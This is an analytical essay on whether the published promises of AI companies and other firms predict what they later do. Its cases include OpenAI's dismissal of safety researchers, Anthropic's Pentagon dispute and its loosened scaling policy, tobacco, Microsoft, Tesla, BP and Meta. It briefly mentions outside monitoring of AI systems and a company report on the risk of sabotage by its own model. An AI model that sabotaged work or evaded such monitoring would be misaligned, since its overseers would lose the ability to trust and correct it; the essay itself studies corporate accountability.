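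OpenAI has given only a short public account of the dismissals. On 9 October it wrote that a thorough investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

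The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, had published their side a day earlier in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that they had followed the working norms of the time and that colleagues could no longer tell where the line was. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the evaluation group OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI systems. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its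 short-term interests.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Both sides describe contact with outsiders but disagree about whether the rules allowed it. A careful company that dismissed people for leaking secrets could call it a breach of trust, and so could a careless one that dismissed people for telling evaluators too much. OpenAI's reluctance to give details isn't very revealing, because employers often avoid discussing former staff in public. The researchers also have their own reputations to defend.

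Even if OpenAI was entirely justified, its remaining researchers now have a reason to tell evaluators less. The three urged the company to keep its promise to let in outside monitors, who will learn much less if nobody wants to explain things to them. OpenAI could reduce the damage by publishing its rules on what employees may share with METR, so that readers could judge whether "clear policies" is a fair description.

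### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A government can withhold more from an AI company than any other customer can. In 2026 the Pentagon used that power against a company that kept to its stated position.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic loosened some of its terms for national security work but kept two limits, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave Anthropic until the 27th to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on the 26th.

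Hegseth formally declared on 3 March that using Claude in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. One official, Emil Michael, argued in a memorandum that Anthropic could alter the model's guardrails. He also cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. He thought this raised concerns that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

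The refusal clearly cost Anthropic business, but how much is uncertain. It lost its Pentagon work, and defense contractors could no longer use Claude on Pentagon projects, though they could use it elsewhere, as MeriTalk reported in April. President Trump had also told all federal agencies to cut ties with the company, but a California judge blocked that order. Anthropic executives said the designation could cost billions of dollars in lost business and reputational harm, according to CGTN (2026). They had reason to give a high figure because they were asking courts to stop the harm. The contract was worth about 1 percent of the $16.8 billion that Anthropic later took in during the third quarter, although the company was smaller in February and couldn't have counted on growing so fast.

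Anthropic may also have gained some goodwill. Nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their own companies to resist the same military pressure, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Anthropic would like to hire such people, but there are no figures to show that any of them moved. Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating to take over the arrangement that Anthropic had rejected. Despite the dispute, Anthropic sold $81.3 billion of shares in November, so investors evidently thought the company could withstand the loss.

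The courts have reached opposite results, because the Pentagon relied on two different laws:

- In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation in March and ruled it unlawful on 27 August. She found that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, and noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with the company it called a risk, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).
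- In Washington, the D.C. Circuit declined in April to suspend the other designation, although it thought Anthropic was likely to "suffer some irreparable harm", as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports. On 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one, under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing.

The judges disagreed about what the government was punishing. Lin wrote that officials wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic for its 'arrogance'" in criticizing them, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety is protected speech, but decided that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. The majority didn't need to find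 bad intentions because, in its view, the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On the majority's reading, an AI leader can publish his views on autonomous weapons, but his company may lose the Pentagon's business if it acts on them.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court hadn't decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. For now, the designation at issue in Washington stands, as does the San Francisco ruling against the other designation.

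The refusal is a stronger costly signal than the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, because an opponent chose the penalty and Anthropic couldn't know how severe it would be. Anthropic had designed the release itself and could limit its losses. If Hasty had published the same two limits to improve its image, it would probably have found a way to accept "any lawful use" before the deadline.

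Anthropic may also have held firm because it feared how its staff would react. If hundreds of researchers would have quit over surveillance of Americans, giving in might have harmed the company more than refusing. In that case the chain of punishment worked, because the limits were specific and employees would have noticed a breach, cared about it, and been able to withhold their work. To predict whether Anthropic will keep these limits, a reader doesn't need to know how much of its firmness came from conviction and how much from fear.

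The evidence is narrow, though, because it concerns two uses of Claude by one customer. Turning down a customer is also easier than holding back the company's best model while competitors sell theirs. Still, the evidence does show that Anthropic will accept a substantial loss of business for at least one stated position.

The punishment may also affect what other leaders are willing to write. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, argued that the 2018 law wasn't meant to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation. Anthropic makes a similar argument in its petition, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If the ruling survives, leaders who hope to sell to the military will have a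 good reason to leave firm limits on military use of AI out of their essays.

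## Did corporate vision statements in other industries predict what companies did?

Broad statements of values mostly didn't predict what companies did, but specific promises did better, at least when keeping them was also good for business. Companies outside AI have published both kinds for decades, and researchers have compared many of them with records of fines, spending and pollution.

### A statement signed by 181 chief executives

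In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of the heads of large American companies, published a statement on the purpose of a corporation. Since 1997 the group had held that corporations exist mainly to serve their shareholders. In the new statement, 181 chief executives committed to delivering value to all *stakeholders*, a term that covers customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders.

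Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023), in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, checked 141 of the signers against a database of federal penalties above $5,000. The comparison group was 3,961 other listed firms, weighted to resemble the signers in size, profitability and several other respects. Signers were 21.2 percentage points more likely to have a violation on record in 2018 or 2020. The gap was 14.3 points for labor laws and 10.8 points for environmental laws. Signers also emitted more carbon per dollar of revenue. There was no sign that any of these gaps narrowed after the companies signed.

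Some of the 21-point gap may reflect company size. Suppose every workplace has a 1 percent chance of a penalty each year. A company with 50 workplaces then has about a 40 percent chance of at least one penalty, and an equally careful company with 100 has about a 63 percent chance. Raghunandan and Rajgopal adjusted for market value and got similar results when they used the number of employees, but a few signers are so large that no other firm is a close match.

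Company size is a poor explanation for the lack of improvement, since most companies don't grow much in two years. The main weakness of this finding is the short follow-up. The first full year after the statement was 2020, also the first year of the pandemic. Adding data from 2021 didn't change the result, but a company that began reforming its factories in 2019 might have needed longer.

Dammann and Lawrence (2024), in *CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*, reached a more favorable conclusion. They argue that an executive who signs and then mistreats workers risks public shaming, so signing should be riskier for insincere executives. Using ratings from the data company Refinitiv, they found that firms whose executives signed scored higher than other firms in 2019 on their treatment of employees, communities, human rights and the environment, and still did in 2021.

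Raghunandan and Rajgopal also found that signers had higher ratings, but they argue that such ratings mostly reward companies for disclosing a lot. The two papers disagree more about which measure to trust than about the facts. Penalties reflect a company's conduct more directly, but they miss offenses that inspectors didn't catch. Even by the ratings, signing predicted faster improvement only for communities and, less reliably, for employees, and not for the environment or human rights.

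Dammann and Lawrence have one result that doesn't depend on ratings. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, signers were 1.8 to 1.9 percentage points more likely than other firms to pull out of Russia. Leaving could be expensive, so it is a better test than a rating. But the comparison covers more than 4,000 firms, many of which can't have had any Russian business to leave, while the signers include many multinationals. Dammann and Lawrence adjusted for size and industry, but that may not fully correct for this difference.

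Many signers may never have intended to change anything. For *Was the Business Roundtable Statement on Corporate Purpose Mostly for Show?*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2020) contacted 173 companies to ask who had approved the decision to sign. Of the 48 that answered, 47 said the chief executive had approved it, not the board, although boards normally vote on major changes of direction. Two companies said that signing affirmed what they already did. If most signers saw it that way, the statement could have been sincere and still have predicted no change.

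The same two scholars later read more than 600 documents from 128 of the companies. In *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?* (2022), they report that 105 companies updated their governance guidelines in the two years after the statement, but only nine changed the wording about the company's purpose. Fifty-seven kept wording that commits directors to serving shareholders and names no one else. Apple updated its guidelines on the first anniversary of the statement and kept such wording.

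A company can raise wages without editing its guidelines, so guidelines are imperfect evidence of conduct. The companies' replies to their own shareholders are better evidence. Investors in 26 of the companies filed proposals on implementing the statement. Every company opposed them, and most replied that signing hadn't required any changes. Their lawyers had reason to deny an obligation, as lawyers who draft a prospectus do. Still, no executive described a planned change, though one who had planned a real change could have done so.

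### Values on company websites

A company's official values are usually even vaguer than the Roundtable's statement. Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2015), in *The value of corporate culture*, concluded that these proclaimed values appear irrelevant to a company's performance. In 2011, they read the websites of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. About 85 percent had a section on culture or values, and 70 percent advertised integrity or something close to it.

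Advertising integrity had no detectable connection with a company's profitability, its market value relative to its assets, or how often it faced class actions. The one exception was customer satisfaction, which was higher at companies that advertised integrity. Guiso and colleagues suggest that the advertised values may be aimed at customers, or that many of them are cheap talk.

The researchers found a link to company performance when they surveyed employees that they hadn't found by reading company websites. Staff at 679 companies rated statements such as "Management's actions match its words". Among the publicly traded companies, those with better ratings tended to be more profitable and to have higher market values. This doesn't prove that integrity causes success, since employees of a thriving company may think better of their bosses. The companies also weren't typical, because they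 had applied to appear on a list of the best places to work.

Profit is an odd test of a value, though, because a company could earn less by living up to its promise of integrity. MIT Sloan Management Review's *When It Comes to Culture, Does Your Company Walk the Talk?* uses a more direct test, comparing the official values of 444 large companies with what their employees wrote on Glassdoor, a website for reviewing employers. The researchers gave a value more weight if the company listed few others, so one of four values counted for more than one of nineteen.

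For all nine values measured, the correlation between a company's emphasis on a value and employees' opinion of that value in reviews was very weak. It was negative for four, including collaboration and diversity. Employees who write reviews may be unusually happy or unhappy. A company may also stress collaboration because its departments don't talk to each other, which would weaken the correlation even if its leaders were trying to improve. In either case, a reader can't tell from a company's list of values what working there is like.

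### Promises about pollution

Researchers can measure pollution more easily than integrity, so they can test environmental promises more strictly. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the American chemical industry responded with Responsible Care, a set of safety and pollution codes that members of the main trade association agreed to follow. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) dates the program to 1989 and describes it as a response to the industry's poor public image.

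For about its first decade, the chemical industry's Responsible Care program had no explicit penalties for members who ignored its codes. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with other chemical companies using the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal record of what each factory releases. Companies that joined polluted more than comparable companies that didn't, and after joining they reduced their pollution more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that such a program is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from the group's reputation without following its codes.

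Their measure relies on releases that factories report themselves, and the inventory can't show whether members became better at preventing accidents, which was the original fear. But Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013) used a different method and also found that members' plants did worse than similar plants outside the program.

The industry later made Responsible Care stricter. A defender quoted in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) replied that the industry had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security program with outside verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that the more successful programs in various industries rely on outside pressure and often use third parties to check compliance. An AI company that lets in outside evaluators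 is accepting the kind of check that Responsible Care lacked at first.

Oil companies' spending on clean energy also fell far short of their talk about it. *The clean energy claims of BP, Chevron, ExxonMobil and Shell* (Li, Trencher and Asuka, 2022) compares the four companies' words, strategies and investments between 2009 and 2020. The companies wrote increasingly about climate and the energy transition, especially BP and Shell. But pledges were more common than concrete actions, and all four businesses still depended on oil and gas. They spent comparatively little on clean energy. They also often disclosed the amounts poorly, which is the main weakness of the data.

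In August 2020, just as the study period ended, BP made a much firmer promise to cut its oil and gas production by 40 percent by 2030. It reduced the target to 25 percent in 2023, after energy prices had soared, and dropped it in 2025. The promise had a number and a date, and anyone could follow BP's output in its accounts, but BP still abandoned it after keeping it became much more expensive.

Corporate emissions targets specify a number and a date. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (*Nature Climate Change*, 2025), Jiang, Kim and Lu examined 1,041 companies with targets that ended in 2020. They found that 633 companies met their targets, 88 missed them, and 320 stopped reporting on them.

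The success rate therefore depends on what happened at the 320 companies that reported no result. It is 61 percent if they all missed their targets, and 88 percent if they did as well as the companies that reported one. The true rate is probably closer to 61 percent, because a company that meets its target has good reason to say so.

Even 61 percent is much better than the Roundtable's record, but a met target is only weak evidence that the company made an effort. Companies chose their own targets, and some will have picked one they expected to reach anyway. The pandemic also cut emissions in 2020, just as the targets fell due.

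The companies that missed their targets faced almost no penalty. The news media covered only three of the 88 failures, and Jiang and colleagues found no significant change in share prices, press sentiment or environmental ratings afterwards, though announcing the targets had improved both press coverage and ratings. In the earlier example, the careless company Hasty kept making promises unless people punished more than about 93 percent of its breaches, far above the roughly 3 percent of failures that the media covered here.

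In one recent study, companies' spending was a better guide than their announcements to whether their performance matched their talk. In *Same Firms, Different Verdicts*, Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki (2026) examined 200 large European companies in heavily polluting sectors in 2023. They scored each company's disclosure and its emissions relative to others in its sector, and measured the gap between talk and performance as the difference between the two scores. The gap was smaller at companies that used more renewable energy and at those that invested a larger share in environmental projects. It was larger at companies that had endorsed a voluntary framework for climate reporting, although only 19 of the 200 hadn't.

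The finding about renewable energy is partly built into the performance score, because buying renewable electricity lowers one of the two kinds of emissions the score counts. It is also the only spending result that remained statistically significant when Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki replaced their measure of disclosure with another agency's rating. One year of data can't show whether the spending made companies more honest or honest companies spent more, but that matters little to a reader who only wants to know which companies' claims to believe.

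### Four famous promises

Four well-known cases let us follow a single promise from the day a leader made it to the day the company kept or dropped it, which the large studies can't do. In two of these cases, promises made in the same text had different outcomes.

In January 1954, weeks after newspapers reported that cigarette tar had caused tumors in mice, American tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement, in more than 400 newspapers. In it, they accepted people's health as a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business". They also promised to fund research into smoking and health through a joint committee, with a respected scientist in charge and a board of independent advisers.

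The tobacco companies kept their promise about research, at least on paper. Their research committee had a scientific director within months, and over the next four decades it and its successor spent hundreds of millions of dollars. An observer who checked in 1960 whether the money had arrived would have concluded that the companies were keeping their word. But they did not keep their promise to put health first. Internal documents that came out in the 1990s showed that the companies had known far more about the dangers of smoking than they admitted, and had used the research program to make those dangers seem unproven. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found that they had deceived the public for about 50 years.

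In his "Trustworthy Computing" memo of 15 January 2002, Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, told all employees that security had to become the company's highest priority. If they had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, he wrote, "we need to choose security". The memo was internal, but the press obtained it almost immediately.

In February, Microsoft stopped writing new code for Windows and had about 8,500 people look for flaws in the existing code. The work was planned for one month but took about two. The company put the cost at $100 million, and its next server system came out late. Large attacks on Windows continued in 2003, partly because many customers still used old software. In 2004, Microsoft began requiring a set of security checks for most of its products, and other software companies later copied them.

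Gates also had a strong commercial reason to make the promise, because two computer worms had spread through Microsoft's software in 2001 and some customers were considering leaving. Microsoft kept the promise less well as that pressure eased. After hackers linked to China broke into US officials' email accounts in 2023, a government review board concluded that Microsoft had moved away from Gates's principle and needed to return to it.

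Elon Musk posted "The Secret Tesla Motors Master Plan" in August 2006, when he was Tesla's chairman and main investor but not yet its chief executive. Under the plan, Tesla would build an electric sports car, use the money to build a more affordable car, and use that money to build an even more affordable one. It would also offer solar power.

Tesla built the cars in the order Musk had described. The Roadster reached customers in 2008, the Model S in 2012 and the Model 3 in 2017. Musk had given no dates, so we can't judge whether Tesla was on time. He had written that the second car would cost about half the Roadster's $89,000, but the cheapest Model S started at $57,400 before tax credits, about 64 percent of the Roadster's price.

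Tesla's Master Plan correctly predicted what the company would make, but its plan to pay for each car with sales of the previous one failed. Tesla sold about 2,450 Roadsters at roughly $110,000 each, for around $270 million in revenue. A single government loan to develop and build the Model S was worth $465 million. Even if the Roadster had cost nothing to build, its sales couldn't have paid for the Model S.

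On 6 March 2019, after a year of scandals about Facebook's handling of personal data, Mark Zuckerberg published an essay promising to rebuild the company's messaging services around privacy. He said that over "the next few years" Facebook would encrypt private messages so that even it couldn't read them, and would let people send messages between Messenger, Instagram and WhatsApp.

There were early signs that Zuckerberg meant it. Chris Cox, who ran the company's apps, left the following week and wrote that the new direction needed leaders who were excited about it. That October, the American, British and Australian governments asked Facebook to stop its encryption plans because encryption would hide crimes against children. Zuckerberg went ahead, but Messenger didn't begin encrypting personal messages by default until December 2023, almost five years after the essay, and Instagram offered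 encryption only as an option. The company connected Messenger and Instagram in 2020 and disconnected them in 2023.

Facebook kept using people's data for advertising, which the essay hadn't promised to stop. As with Zuckerberg's 2026 essay, a reader who checked only his promises would have missed the subject most important to Facebook's revenue.

### Which promises did companies keep?

The table separates the promises within each text, because companies kept some and not others.

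| Promise | Specific? | In the company's interest? | Did money move soon? | Could outsiders check? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco: fund research | Fairly, though with no amount | Yes, it reassured smokers | Yes, within months | The spending, but not the motive | Kept on paper |
| Tobacco: put health first | No | No | No | Not for about 40 years | Broken |
| Microsoft: security before features | Partly, as a rule for choosing | Yes, while customers were angry | Yes, within weeks | Partly, by counting flaws | Kept for years, then faded |
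| Tesla: three cars, each cheaper | Yes, except for dates | Yes, it was the whole business | Yes, it already had | Yes | Kept, at a higher price |
| Facebook: encrypt messages | Yes, except for a firm date | Mixed | Staff time, but no published sum | Yes | Partly kept, late |
| Facebook: connect three apps | Yes | At first | Staff time, but no published sum | Yes | Partly kept, then reversed |

Self-interest comes closest to explaining the outcomes. Tesla would have gone bankrupt without cars to sell. Microsoft put security first while its customers demanded it, and BP cut its target when oil became more profitable. Encryption is the hardest case to explain this way, because Facebook introduced it on Messenger despite pressure from three governments, but the company also had a commercial reason, since people were moving from public posts to private messages.

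This makes it harder for a reader to judge a leader's character. Musk would have wanted to build cheaper cars whether or not he had posted the plan. Readers learned Tesla's strategy from it, but it didn't show that he would give anything up. Most safety promises matter only when keeping them costs money, and companies have a much worse record on promises of that kind. Responsible Care, BP's target and the tobacco companies' promise to put health first all committed companies to accepting costs for the benefit of others.

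Companies kept specific promises more often than vague ones, but the wording may not be the reason. A company that doubts it can cut emissions by 20 percent will tend to promise "leadership on climate" instead, which leaves the specific targets to companies that already expected to meet them. If a regulator forced every company to name a number, many more might fail. The reason matters less to a reader, because a leader's willingness to name a number is informative either way.

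Within weeks, Microsoft stopped work on Windows, its most important product, for two months. This early spending was a good sign because it made sense only if the company wanted safer software. The tobacco companies also spent money quickly, but they funded research, which served them whether or not they cared about health. Early spending is therefore more informative when the money would have been wasted if the company hadn't meant what it said.

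Outsiders' ability to check a company's claims helped only when someone used it. Anyone could see whether Tesla had built a car. Readers could also have looked up the 88 missed emissions targets, but journalists covered only three. Outsiders also tend to check whatever is easiest to see, which for the tobacco companies was whether a research committee existed, not whether its work was independent.

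Six promises from four texts are too few for a statistical test, and their features overlap. Tesla's promise was specific, profitable, funded and visible, so we can't tell from its success which of these mattered. The larger studies provide some evidence that specific targets and spending predict what companies do. They provide less evidence for self-interest, which none of them measured directly.

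### Does the pattern carry over to AI?

The four cases are unrepresentative because they are famous. People remember Tesla's plan because the company succeeded, and the Frank Statement because it became evidence in court. Ordinary promises that were half kept or forgotten leave less of a trace. Musk's sequel to the Tesla plan predicted less well. In July 2016 he published "Master Plan, Part Deux", in which Tesla's cars would learn to drive themselves and earn money for their owners when idle. Almost nine years later, Tesla opened a small taxi service in one city, using its own cars with employees on board. Unlike the first plan, the sequel depended on technology that nobody had yet built, as do many promises in AI essays.

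The emissions study avoids this problem because Jiang and colleagues started with every target they could find rather than with outcomes. Its drawback for a reader of AI essays is that most of its 1,041 targets were obscure, while thousands of people read what Amodei, Altman and Zuckerberg write. Reporters would probably notice if Anthropic shut out its evaluators. AI companies may therefore keep visible promises more often than companies kept their emissions targets, but the extra attention doesn't make them more likely to keep promises that only insiders can check.

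The companies also differ in who controls them. BP dropped its production target after the chief executive who set it had left and an activist investor, Elliott, had bought a stake. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so no investor can force him to abandon a promise. His statements should therefore be a better guide to what the company will do, but only for as long as he agrees with them. In October 2021, two and a half years after the privacy essay, he renamed the company Meta and made virtual worlds its priority, and nobody could overrule that decision either. Altman has no such control over OpenAI, so BP is a closer comparison for him.

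There is a little evidence on ownership in general. Guiso and colleagues found that employees of listed companies rated their managers' integrity somewhat lower than employees of similar private companies did. Among listed companies, ratings were also lower where one shareholder owned at least 5 percent. A 5 percent stake can be far smaller than a founder's majority, but the finding is a reason not to assume that a powerful owner makes a company more faithful to its word. Companies that had started with venture capital, as most AI companies did, showed no drop in integrity after listing.

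AI also changes faster than chemicals or oil, which gives leaders more occasions to reconsider. If a company in an ordinary industry has a 5 percent chance each year of abandoning a promise because circumstances have changed, about 60 percent of its promises survive for ten years. If circumstances in AI change three times as fast, and the yearly chance is 15 percent, about 60 percent survive for only three years. At that rate, a ten-year promise has about a 20 percent chance of surviving, and a six-month promise has about a 92 percent chance.

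One advantage of fast change is that readers find out sooner whether companies keep their promises. It took about 40 years for documents to expose the tobacco companies, and more than four years for BP to drop its production target. An AI company that promises to test its next model before release may have to do so within a few months, when its readers will be largely the same people.

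## How have AI leaders' own promises and forecasts held up?

AI companies have dropped or reinterpreted several of their firmest promises, often before they had to give up much to keep them. Their leaders' forecasts of what AI would be able to do have held up better, but at least one forecast greatly overestimated how quickly people would start using it.

Every company's statements are interpreted here as an ordinary reader would have understood them on the day they appeared. Companies' later explanations are included but don't change that interpretation. A forecast that something "could" or "may" happen earns little credit for coming true, because it wouldn't have been wrong if the thing hadn't happened.

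### Four promises

| Date and source | Exact words | Test | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018, Google | No weapons or anything else "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury" | Does the limit still stand? | No, Google removed it in February 2025 |
| July 2023, OpenAI | "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for aligning superintelligence | Has alignment research received this much? | No public figures show it; the four years end in July 2027 |
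| Autumn 2023, Anthropic | A "commitment to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if safeguards fall behind | Must Anthropic still pause, whatever its competitors do? | No, Anthropic dropped this in February 2026 |
| July 2024, Zuckerberg | "open source is necessary for a positive AI future" | Does Meta still release the weights of its best models? | It stopped, then opened a new model in August 2026 |

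OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* gave an amount, a baseline and a deadline for its pledge of computing power, but no schedule. According to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), the Superalignment team never learned whether to expect 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent at first and most of the total in the fourth year. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received close to 20 percent, and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. They spoke anonymously, and OpenAI didn't comment.

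The pledge also amounted to a smaller share of OpenAI's computing power each year, because it covered only what the company had secured by July 2023. If the company's total tripled every year, the 20 percent pledged in 2023 would be less than 1 percent of the total three years later.

OpenAI disputes that it changed the pledge. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz (2024), US senators asked whether the company would honor it. OpenAI replied that the pledge had always applied to safety work across the company, and Altman said much the same in a post quoted by NDTV. The original announcement partly supports this account, since OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI had set the computing power aside for aligning superintelligence and had described its work on the safety of current models as separate. Under the 2024 wording, checking ChatGPT for bias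 could count toward the 20 percent. OpenAI has until July 2027 to keep the literal promise, but the team it announced alongside the promise didn't get the computing power.

Google made its promise after an outcry over Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. The company let the contract lapse and published its AI principles, according to EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025). Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, set out limits on weapons and surveillance in 2018, which DatacenterDynamics quotes. Google has since replaced those limits with a promise of "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", as quoted in The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2025). An outsider would find it much harder to show that Google's oversight wasn't "appropriate" than to show that it was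 building a weapon.

According to TRT World's *Google quietly drops its promise to keep AI out of warfare* (2025), Hassabis and his colleague James Manyika explained that the technology had evolved since 2018. They also wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). That is a reason to work with democratic governments, but it doesn't explain why Google needed to drop its ban on surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms".

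### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic came closer than most of its competitors to promising to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set out levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each required. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect and said it was adopting the policy unilaterally. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

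Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It writes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally".

Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. It also said that the political climate was against regulation and that some of the highest requirements might be impossible for one company to meet. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by Futurism. According to Semafor, a board member wrote of avoiding "tying [ourselves] to the mast", a phrase close to what political scientists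 mean by tying one's hands.

Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it looked, because a footnote contained an escape clause, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2023 the clause covered only an extreme emergency, but from the second version on, it let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic let people believe the commitment was binding, but they still prefer the new policy to a promise the company wouldn't have kept. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, is less forgiving. He writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic is basically giving up on hard commitments.

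Anthropic also changed or missed smaller parts of the policy around the time they would have started to matter:

- In 2023, Anthropic committed to writing its fourth level of safeguards, ASL-4, before it reached the third, ASL-3. It switched on ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, and in February 2026 it still described ASL-4 as largely undefined. (It had switched them on as a precaution, so it could argue that it hadn't definitely reached the third level.)
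- In the same month that it switched on the ASL-3 safeguards, it narrowed the security standard they had to meet, so that they no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders.
- On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. Crossing it would have required a formal case that Anthropic had dealt with the risks. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a much higher one.

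Each change could have an innocent explanation, and in the last case Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by its model. Together, though, the changes are what one would expect from a company that moves its limits as it approaches them.

Anthropic kept the commitments that were practical for it to keep. Its ASL-3 safeguards, which are mainly meant to stop people from using Claude to make chemical or biological weapons, are still in place, and the company called their cost reasonable. It also reported its own lapses, including a round of tests that it finished three days late.

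### Meta's open models

In his July 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Zuckerberg argues for open models more than he promises them. He published it alongside Llama 3.1, Meta's best model at the time, which anyone could download. He explained that Meta could afford this because "selling access to AI models isn't our business model". Readers could reasonably expect Meta to keep releasing its best models openly.

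In April 2025 Meta released two Llama 4 models openly but held back the largest, Behemoth. A year later it released Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence lab, without the weights. In August 2026 Zuckerberg promised to "resume" open releases, conceding that Meta had stopped them. Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer at about the same time, so he has at least begun to keep the newer promise.

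Zuckerberg's reasons for what Meta shares openly have shifted. In his 2025 essay, he gave safety as a reason for Meta to be careful about what it open-sourced. On an earnings call the same day, he also wondered whether sharing very large models would mainly help competitors. By August 2026, he was arguing that spreading superintelligence widely is the safer course. The commercial reason fits all of these decisions better than the safety reason.

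### Two larger scorecards

The voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House provide a larger sample than four famous promises. The White House obtained eight commitments from 15 companies in 2023 and from Apple in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned them into 30 yes-or-no tests, such as whether a company pays outsiders who find flaws in its AI systems. Two researchers independently scored every company on every test, using only what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about 76 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

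The average company passed 53 percent of the tests. Apple came last, with 13 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The average for this commitment is 17 percent in the paper's abstract but 22.9 percent in its results. Only the lower figure is possible, because the other five companies each passed at most two of the three tests, so the average can't be above 21 percent.

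A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, not that the company did nothing. Apple may guard its model weights well without saying so publicly. A pass can also be weak evidence that a company kept its commitment. Companies that make no image or audio models automatically passed the tests on labeling AI-generated images and audio. Meta passed the test on protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although its encryption prevents the detection of some abuse. The study also can't show whether the commitments changed any company's behavior.

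OpenAI ranked first in the year it dissolved its Superalignment team. It failed the test on empowering its trust and safety teams, but that was only one of 30 tests, and the White House commitments didn't include its 20 percent pledge. A company can therefore score well overall while falling short on the promise its readers care about most.

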